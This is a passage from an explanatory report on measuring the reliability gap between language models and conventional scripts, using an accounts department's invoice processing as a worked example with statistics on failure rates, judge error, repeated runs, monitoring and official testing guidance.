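Microsoft similarly distinguished between tasks for models and tasks for formulas in its guidance on Excel's COPILOT function, which let users send a request to a language model from a cell. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* recommended the function for summarising, classifying and generating text. It told users to choose ordinary formulas such as SUM, AVERAGE and IF for numerical calculations that had to be accurate or reproducible, and XLOOKUP for lookups within a workbook. It also advised against using the function for financial reporting or legal documents. An earlier version of the page warned that results might change on recalculation.

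Someone with a table of invoices could therefore have used COPILOT to label each purchase as "travel" or "equipment", and SUM to total each category. They would still have needed to check the labels, because a mislabeled invoice would be added to the wrong total.

That guidance no longer applies because the function is gone. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) announced the removal on 14 September 2026 and directed users to the Copilot side pane. The function had never fully launched to the public, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*. Microsoft said it removed the function to streamline Copilot in Excel and did not cite unreliability.

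Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* explains that Copilot now works through Excel's own formulas, tables and charts, which users can edit. This makes its output closer to a reusable program. If Copilot inserts a SUM formula, for example, Excel can recalculate it next month without calling a model. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* still tells users to verify everything Copilot creates, including formulas. A user can check one formula and copy it down a column, but must check each label that Copilot types into a cell.

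### Repeatable at every stage

A system can also use the model in every task and still be made repeatable. Suzuki tested such a system, built around the open model Gemma 4 31B, in his October 2026 study of medical device documents. The system extracts each document's text, splits it into passages, and finds the six that best match a requirement. The model then judges whether the device meets the requirement and quotes its evidence, and a fixed rule looks for each quotation in the source.

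Suzuki ran the system on 337 public documents about blood glucose meters, producing 776 assessments. He then repeated the work after interruptions, with the documents in a different order, on another day, and on another machine with the same type of GPU. Every stage produced identical output each time.

Fixing the model alone would not have made the results repeatable, because the output of other software can also vary between runs. When Suzuki turned off the repeatable mode of the software that reads scanned pages, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 documents with such pages. Rebuilding a widely used search index from the same data with its default settings changed the results for 3 of 33 queries.

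The system took 18% longer to run in his test with several requests at once, and it needs its own GPU and fixed settings. When he reduced the amount of text the server processed at once, with eight assessments running together, six labels changed in one run and eight in another. The choice of model is also narrower, because one model he tried could not run in the repeatable mode.

The quotation rule removed 41 quotations that did not appear in the passages they cited, and changed 32 labels to "cannot determine" because no evidence remained. The rule catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the label. Suzuki did not measure how often the assessments were correct or whether experts would find them useful.

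Repeatability saves some checking, since an expert who has approved an assessment needn't review it again if the system reproduces it. But approving the assessment of one glucose meter doesn't show that the model has judged the next meter correctly.

### Tasks without an exact specification

A program needs rules for reaching the right answer, and some everyday tasks lack them. The amount due on a scanned invoice has an exact answer, but people can't easily write rules that find it on every layout. Other tasks have no exact answer to test against, such as apologising to an angry customer, choosing which complaints are urgent, or summarising the important parts of a meeting.

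Some of these tasks become exact once people settle the rules. An invoice for dinner with a client at a hotel could count as travel or entertainment, and a program can sort it as soon as the company decides which. But making these decisions may take most of the effort. Trooskens and colleagues call this the "specification problem" and say that users often have to revise their instructions repeatedly.

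Programs can handle some loosely defined tasks. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that grade how well a passage answers a search query. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for a sentence about the founding that contains 1865 or 1878. Three separately written programs grade each passage, and the system averages their grades and rounds down.

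Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and grading then required no model calls. On three collections, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but this is weaker evidence than a fresh test because the researchers had used those collections to develop and pilot the method. When the researchers also supplied a few human grades for each query, the programs matched or came close to models given the same grades. On all seven collections, they either beat the models or came within about 0.05 of them on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect.

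This works because the assessors had written grading guidelines and each query came with many passages to grade. A new query needs a new program. Someone writing a single letter of apology has no guidelines and only one text to grade, although a short script could still check that the letter gives the right refund amount and order number.

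## How to measure the gap for a given task

Published failure rates and time savings come from other people's work, so a company choosing between a model and a script has to compare them on its own. Suppose an accounts department receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. For years, a script has read the amount due and the due date from the regular suppliers' invoices, and staff have typed in the rest. To find out whether a language model would do better, the department could follow eight steps:

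1. Define a failure, and grade failures by the harm they do.
2. Record which kinds of invoice arrive, and how often.
3. Draw test invoices from that mix.
4. Run both tools on the same invoices.
5. Run the model several times on some of them, and vary the wording of the request.
6. Judge the answers without knowing which tool gave them.
7. Time the prompting, checking and correcting.
8. Test again after every change of model.

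### Hunting for faults or estimating the failure rate

A programmer who wants to improve the script would test it on the most awkward invoices, because those are the most likely to expose a fault. Zhao calls this debug testing. In acceptance testing, a tester treats the tool as if it were already in use and checks whether the evidence supports a claim about how often it will fail. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres a learner finds hard, and acceptance testing to the driving exam.

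A failure rate from a debug test can be badly wrong as a forecast. Suppose invoices in foreign currencies make up 5% of the department's mix, but a tester who expects trouble makes them 100 of the 300 test cases. The model fails on ten of those and on two of the other 200, which is 4% of the test. In ordinary use it would fail on

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

of invoices. Reweighting of this kind lets a tester use hard cases in an estimate, as Zhao notes, but it can't make up for kinds of invoice that the test left out. Zhao also considers difficult public benchmarks closer to debug tests than to acceptance tests.

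### What counts as a failure

For the department, a correct answer might need the right amount, in the right currency, and the right due date. The department has to choose whether to count failures per invoice or per field. If a tool gets the amount wrong 1% of the time and the due date wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 2% of invoices contain a mistake.

Grading the failures keeps a harmless slip from counting as much as a large overpayment:

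| Severity | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The due date is two days early | The supplier gets its money sooner |
| Moderate | The due date is a month late | A reminder and perhaps a late fee |
| Severe | The tool reads £1,250 as £12,500 | The company overpays and has to recover the money |

It also makes sense for the department to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal creates work but no wrong payment. The script refuses by stopping when it doesn't recognise a layout, and a model can refuse by replying that a scan is unreadable. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were right more often than earlier ones, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. A single score for correctness would show the increase in right answers but not the increase in wrong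 ones.

### The mix of requests

Suppose a model fails on 1% of drafting requests and 10% of extraction requests. Two colleagues use it, one mostly to draft letters and the other mostly to extract data from invoices.

| User | Drafting | Extraction | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter writer | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% |
| Invoice clerk | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1% |

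The clerk encounters nearly five times as many failures with the same model, which is why Zhao calls reliability user-specific. Users also have different requirements. Someone forecasting next year's spending may not care about the pence or the due date.

The department can find its own mix of invoices by counting a few months' worth by supplier, layout, language, currency and scan quality. It can then draw test cases at random from the invoices that have arrived since anyone last repaired the script or edited the model's instructions. Older invoices would make the script look more reliable than it is, because a programmer has already fixed it to handle them. A random draw may still miss rare but important kinds, such as credit notes, so it helps to add some and reweight the results to match the actual mix.

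### Running both tools

Measuring the gap requires testing the existing script and the model on the same invoices, so that neither happens to get an easier set. The script's results then provide a non-AI baseline. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has noted that many AI evaluations lack a relevant human or other non-AI baseline.

Running the model once per invoice doesn't show how much its results vary. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a guide to testing language models on software tasks, gives an invented example comparing three models. The model with the highest score on a single run, 65.8%, has the lowest average over a hundred runs, 32.8%. The script needs only a second run, to confirm that its results are repeatable.

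How much to vary the wording depends on how people will use the model. If the department sends every invoice with the same fixed instructions, the test should vary the invoices. If ten clerks each type their own request, the test should also include the ways they phrase it. Zhao calls success across such equivalent inputs local probabilistic robustness, and estimating it requires knowing how often each version occurs. A study by Sclar and colleagues, which Zhao cites, found that changing only the format of a prompt could shift the accuracy of an early Llama model by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is a worst case and doesn't show how often real users choose a bad format.

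### How many invoices are enough?

A test without any failures doesn't prove that a tool never fails. If its failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is an upper bound with 95% confidence.

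| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

A small test can rule out a bad tool but can't show that a tool is excellent. The same is true of a script if the tester picks the test cases at random and knows nothing else about the script. But a programmer can read the script and see that it treats every invoice with a given layout the same way, which nobody can yet do with a language model.

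When a test does contain failures, the result needs an interval. Six failures in 300 trials is a rate of 2%. Ortin recommends the Wilson interval for results that are either right or wrong:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For six failures in 300, the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives 0.4% to 3.6%. When there are no observed failures, that formula wrongly puts the failure rate at exactly zero with no uncertainty.

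The decision should depend on the interval. In Zhao's invented example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if the upper 95% bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the model. It has too little evidence that the model is reliable enough, though the model may still be.

Ortin suggests running trials until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out, rather than fixing the number in advance. An interval two percentage points wide takes about 800 trials for a tool that fails 2% of the time and more than 6,000 for one that fails 20% of the time. The department could stop much sooner in the second case, since a 20% failure rate would rule the tool out anyway.

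### Repeated runs are not new evidence

These calculations require independent trials. If the department runs 60 invoices five times each, it has 300 results, but an invoice that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again. Statisticians describe this with a within-case correlation, which is 0 if knowing one run's result doesn't help predict another run of the same invoice, and 1 if all runs of an invoice end the same way. For k runs of each case and a correlation of ρ,

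equivalent independent trials = total runs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent trials. Six failures in the 300 runs would still be a rate of 2%, but the interval would widen to about 0.6% to 7.0%. If every invoice always gave the same result, the 300 runs would be equivalent to only 60 independent trials.

The correlation can differ between tasks even when the average scores match. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions, with a group of models averaging about 83% on each. On word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On logic puzzles, the reverse was true. NIST also separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.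 The department wants to know its accuracy on the wider population, because next month's invoices will be new, but that estimate is more uncertain.

The best plan is probably to run 300 different invoices once and then run 60 of them four more times. The first 300 runs are used to estimate the failure rate, and the repeats show how consistent the results are for the same invoice. However, invoices from the same supplier are not fully independent. If 20 suppliers each sent 15 invoices, and results within a supplier have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 invoices provide about as much information as 79 independent ones.

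### Errors by the judge

A person or program has to decide which answers are right. The comparison is fairest if the department puts both tools' answers into the same format, shuffles them and hides which tool produced each. Bias is unlikely to have much effect when the answer is an exact amount, but a judge who is excited about the model may be more lenient toward its answer when an invoice reads "payment due on receipt" and the tools give different dates.

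Judges also make honest mistakes. If a tool's true failure rate is p, and the judge misses a share m of the failures and wrongly rejects a share a of the right answers, the test will give a failure rate of

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the script actually fails on 0.14% of invoices and the model on 1.43%, about ten times as many. A judge who misses 20% of failures and wrongly rejects 3% of right answers would measure failure rates of 3.1% and 4.1%. The model would look only a third worse, because most of the rejected answers for both tools would be correct. The easiest remedy is for a second person to recheck every rejected answer, since there will be few of them if both tools are good.

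A language model can do the first round of judging, but Zhao notes that it can favour answers because of their position, length or resemblance to its own writing. Two models that agree may share a bias. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) therefore recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Human judgements also need checking, since participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues overlooked some wrong answers, especially on difficult questions.

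The script wrote most of the department's payment records, so they shouldn't be used alone as the answer key. The script would get a perfect score on the records it wrote, and the model would lose a point whenever it corrected one of the script's mistakes. A person should therefore read the invoice whenever the model and the records disagree, and also read a random sample of the invoices on which they agree. If a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, probably no more than about 1% of the agreed answers are wrong. That bound is loose for a script that may fail once in 700 invoices, so measuring its failure rate accurately would require reading many more.

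### Timing the work

To measure time, the department can toss a coin for each batch of twenty invoices to decide whether staff use the script or the model. Staff should record the minutes they spend preparing requests, waiting, checking, correcting, and typing in whatever the tool rejected. METR counted only active human time in its comparison of two models, which is sensible when a tool can run overnight. The total should also include time spent maintaining the script.

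To measure how well staff check the answers, rather than how long they take, the department could plant 20 known mistakes and count how many the staff find. If they find 16, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. The true rate may be lower in ordinary work, because people are more alert when mistakes turn up often, so it is better to spread the planted mistakes over several weeks. The department should remove them before anyone pays a supplier.

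### The gap as a table

The table below lists wrong payments, refusals and minutes separately, because combining them into one score would require weights that depend on the user. The numbers are invented and describe a test on one month's 2,000 invoices.

| Measure | Script | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of invoices answered | 70% | 98% | Model answers 28 points more |
| Failure rate on the 1,400 both answered | 0.14% (2) | 1.43% (20) | Model 1.3 points higher |
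| Ratio of those failure rates | | | 10 to 1, or one power of ten |
| Same outcome in five runs, on 200 invoices | 100% | 96% | Model 4 points lower |
| Silent errors, as a share of all invoices | 0.1% (2) | 3.8% (76) | Model 3.7 points higher |
| Severe failures | 1 | 12 | Model has 11 more |
| Net time saved, answers unchecked | 45 hours | 65 hours | Model saves 20 hours more |
| Net time saved, model's answers checked | 45 hours | 38.5 hours | Model saves 6.5 hours less |

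The difference and the ratio are both useful. A difference of 1.3 points means the department has to deal with 18 more wrong answers on those 1,400 invoices. The ratio shows how much the model would have to improve to match the script. Powers of ten are a suitable scale for the ratio because failure rates can range from one in ten to one in a million, and small tests rarely support more precision. With counts of only 2 and 20, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 88 if the two counts are independent.

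Most of the model's mistakes are on the 600 invoices that the script refused. The model answered 560 of those and got 56 wrong. An overall failure rate would compare the script's results on easy invoices with the model's results on all kinds. Counting refusals as failures would reverse the ranking, with the script failing on 30.1% of invoices and the model on 5.8%.

The time savings assume that typing in an invoice takes two minutes, so 2,000 take about 67 hours. With the script, staff spend 20 hours typing in the invoices it refuses and 100 minutes maintaining it. With the model, running it and typing in the 40 invoices it refuses takes 100 minutes. Checking its other 1,960 answers at 45 seconds each takes another 24.5 hours, and correcting the 60 mistakes found takes two hours more, after which 16 mistakes remain.

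Staff make mistakes too. If they mistype 1% of the 600 invoices, they add six wrong entries to the two already counted for the script's route, making eight. The next table subtracts the time lost to all the remaining mistakes.

| What the figures are for | Time lost per mistake | Script | Model, unchecked | Model, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rough spending forecast | 1 minute | 44.9 hours saved | 63.7 hours saved | 38.2 hours saved |
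| Paying suppliers | 1 hour | 37 hours saved | 11 hours lost | 22.5 hours saved |

The unchecked model is better for the forecast, and the script is better for payments. The two are equally good when a mistake wastes about 18 minutes. A company mainly worried about the 12 severe failures might reject unchecked use no matter how much time it saved.

The table also shows something that a single score for each tool would not, which is that combining the script and the model saves slightly more time than using the script alone. If the script reads the 1,400 invoices it recognises and staff check the model's answers on the rest, the department saves about 55 hours before counting mistakes. The 14 remaining mistakes take an hour each, which reduces the saving to about 41 hours.

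### After the model changes

A test result applies only to the set-up tested. For a language model, Zhao counts the model, the instructions, the settings, any document search, the filters and the routing of requests as part of the set-up. An old result can also become misleading if the mix of invoices or the judge changes. The script needs retesting less often, mainly after a repair or when a supplier redesigns its invoices.

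The department can rerun the old test invoices on a new model and count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If the new model corrects eight answers and breaks two, that is only weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good models would give a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. If someone keeps adjusting the instructions until the old invoices all pass, those invoices have become a debug test, and the department needs fresh ones to estimate the failure rate.

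Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests. This also helps catch changes to a hosted model whose name stays the same. For example, staff could check 50 new invoices a week and investigate if three or more are wrong. If the failure rate had jumped from 1% to 10%, they would have about an 89% chance of noticing in the first week. If the rate stayed at 1%, they would get a false alarm about one week in seventy. A rise from 1% to 2% could go unnoticed for months.

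### Official guidance and legal duties

The newest of several drafts on testing AI that NIST published in 2026 is SP 2400-801, dated 24 November and open for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that some US agencies now use for AI.) An uplift study measures whether people do a task better with AI than with what they used before, such as an internet search, so guidance on these studies is the type of official guidance closest to the department's question. NIST (2026) also lists measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks among its aims.

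Earlier drafts cover other parts of the procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a January draft, AI 800-2, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method organisations can use to build tests around their own goals. A pilot by NIST (2025) combined model tests, deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave, and trials by ordinary users. This guidance is voluntary.

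*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the international network's first guidance, written by members from ten countries and blocs including the EU, Japan and Kenya. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It says they should define what they want to measure before they start, and make the test as close to real use as is practical. It doesn't cover agents or uplift studies, so it meets only part of the department's needs.

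Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to put more emphasis on reliability by making repeated runs a basic requirement rather than an optional setting, and by having evaluators report the severity of failures as well as averages. It adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but only from systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold. These systems must also perform consistently throughout their life, and providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

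Those duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Software that only reads supplier invoices would not normally count as high-risk, so the accounts department will probably have to get its accuracy figures by contract.

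### What to ask a supplier

Accuracy claims are hard to interpret without the details of the test. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is piloting an AI system that blacks out private information in public records before release. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* gives an error rate below 5%. It also reports that the system made 148,813 redactions in a batch of 13,089 pages and left no name, personal address or identifying number visible "in the pages manually reviewed".

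A buyer would first want to know what the 5% is a percentage of, since 5% of the documents in that batch would be about 55, while 5% of the redactions would be more than 7,400. The number of pages people reviewed matters just as much. If they had chosen 300 pages at random and found no missed details, the upper bound on the share of pages with a missed detail would be about 1%, or roughly 130 pages in the batch. If they had chosen 30, the upper bound would be about 1,300 pages. HHS analysts review and approve the system's suggestions, which reduces the risk, but approving a suggestion is easier than noticing a name the system missed.

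Zhao sets out the contents of a record that connects a reliability claim to its evidence. Adapted for the accounts department, a request to a supplier might ask for:

- the definition of a failure, with counts at each level of severity
- where the test invoices came from, and the mix of layouts, languages and currencies
- the number of different invoices and suppliers, the number of runs of each, and the interval around the failure rate
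- the number of refusals, and whether the failure rate includes them
- who or what judged the answers, and how often the judge was wrong
- the exact version of the model, instructions and settings
- notice before any of these change, and time to test the new version
- the individual answers, not just the averages

The most useful thing a buyer can request from a supplier is a trial on the buyer's own recent invoices, with the buyer keeping the answer key. A supplier with excellent results on clean British invoices may not know how its product handles crumpled Portuguese ones. Some public buyers may get help with this, because NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

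### Is the test worth its cost?

Measuring the gap can take longer than a task is worth. Someone with forty emails to add up could check the total by hand in less time than it would take to design an experiment.

The department can estimate whether a test will save more time than it takes. At two minutes each, it would take about 13 hours to read the invoices on which the model and the records disagree (at most 84 in the invented example) and a sample of 300 others. Preparation, timing and analysis might bring the total to 40 hours. If there is a one-in-four chance that the department would otherwise pick the wrong tool and lose 20 hours a month, the test saves five hours a month on average and makes up the 40 hours in eight months. A business with 20 invoices a month would save three minutes a month on average and need more than 60 years to make up the same 40 hours.

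Models change so often that the department may have to test again within the eight months it needs to recover the cost. Later tests should be much cheaper because the definitions, answer key and scoring program already exist.

A smaller test can be worthwhile. A tool that fails on 10% of invoices has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 independent trials, so an hour's work will usually expose a poor one. If all 30 results are correct, the user can rely on the tool where a failure rate of several per cent would do little harm, and keep checking its output everywhere else. People who already check every answer can write down the mistakes they find and how long the checks take. After a few months, they will have most of the gap table for almost no extra work, though it will leave out any errors their checks missed.

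Even the full procedure has limits. Zhao presents the approach as a research agenda that nobody has validated as a whole, and notes that sparse data may support only a cautious bound, or no claim at all. The international network also considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. Testing for failures as rare as one in 10,000 would take 30,000 invoices, which is 15 months of the department's supply. A company that needs that level of reliability would do better to limit the damage from each failure, for instance by having a person approve every payment above £5,000.
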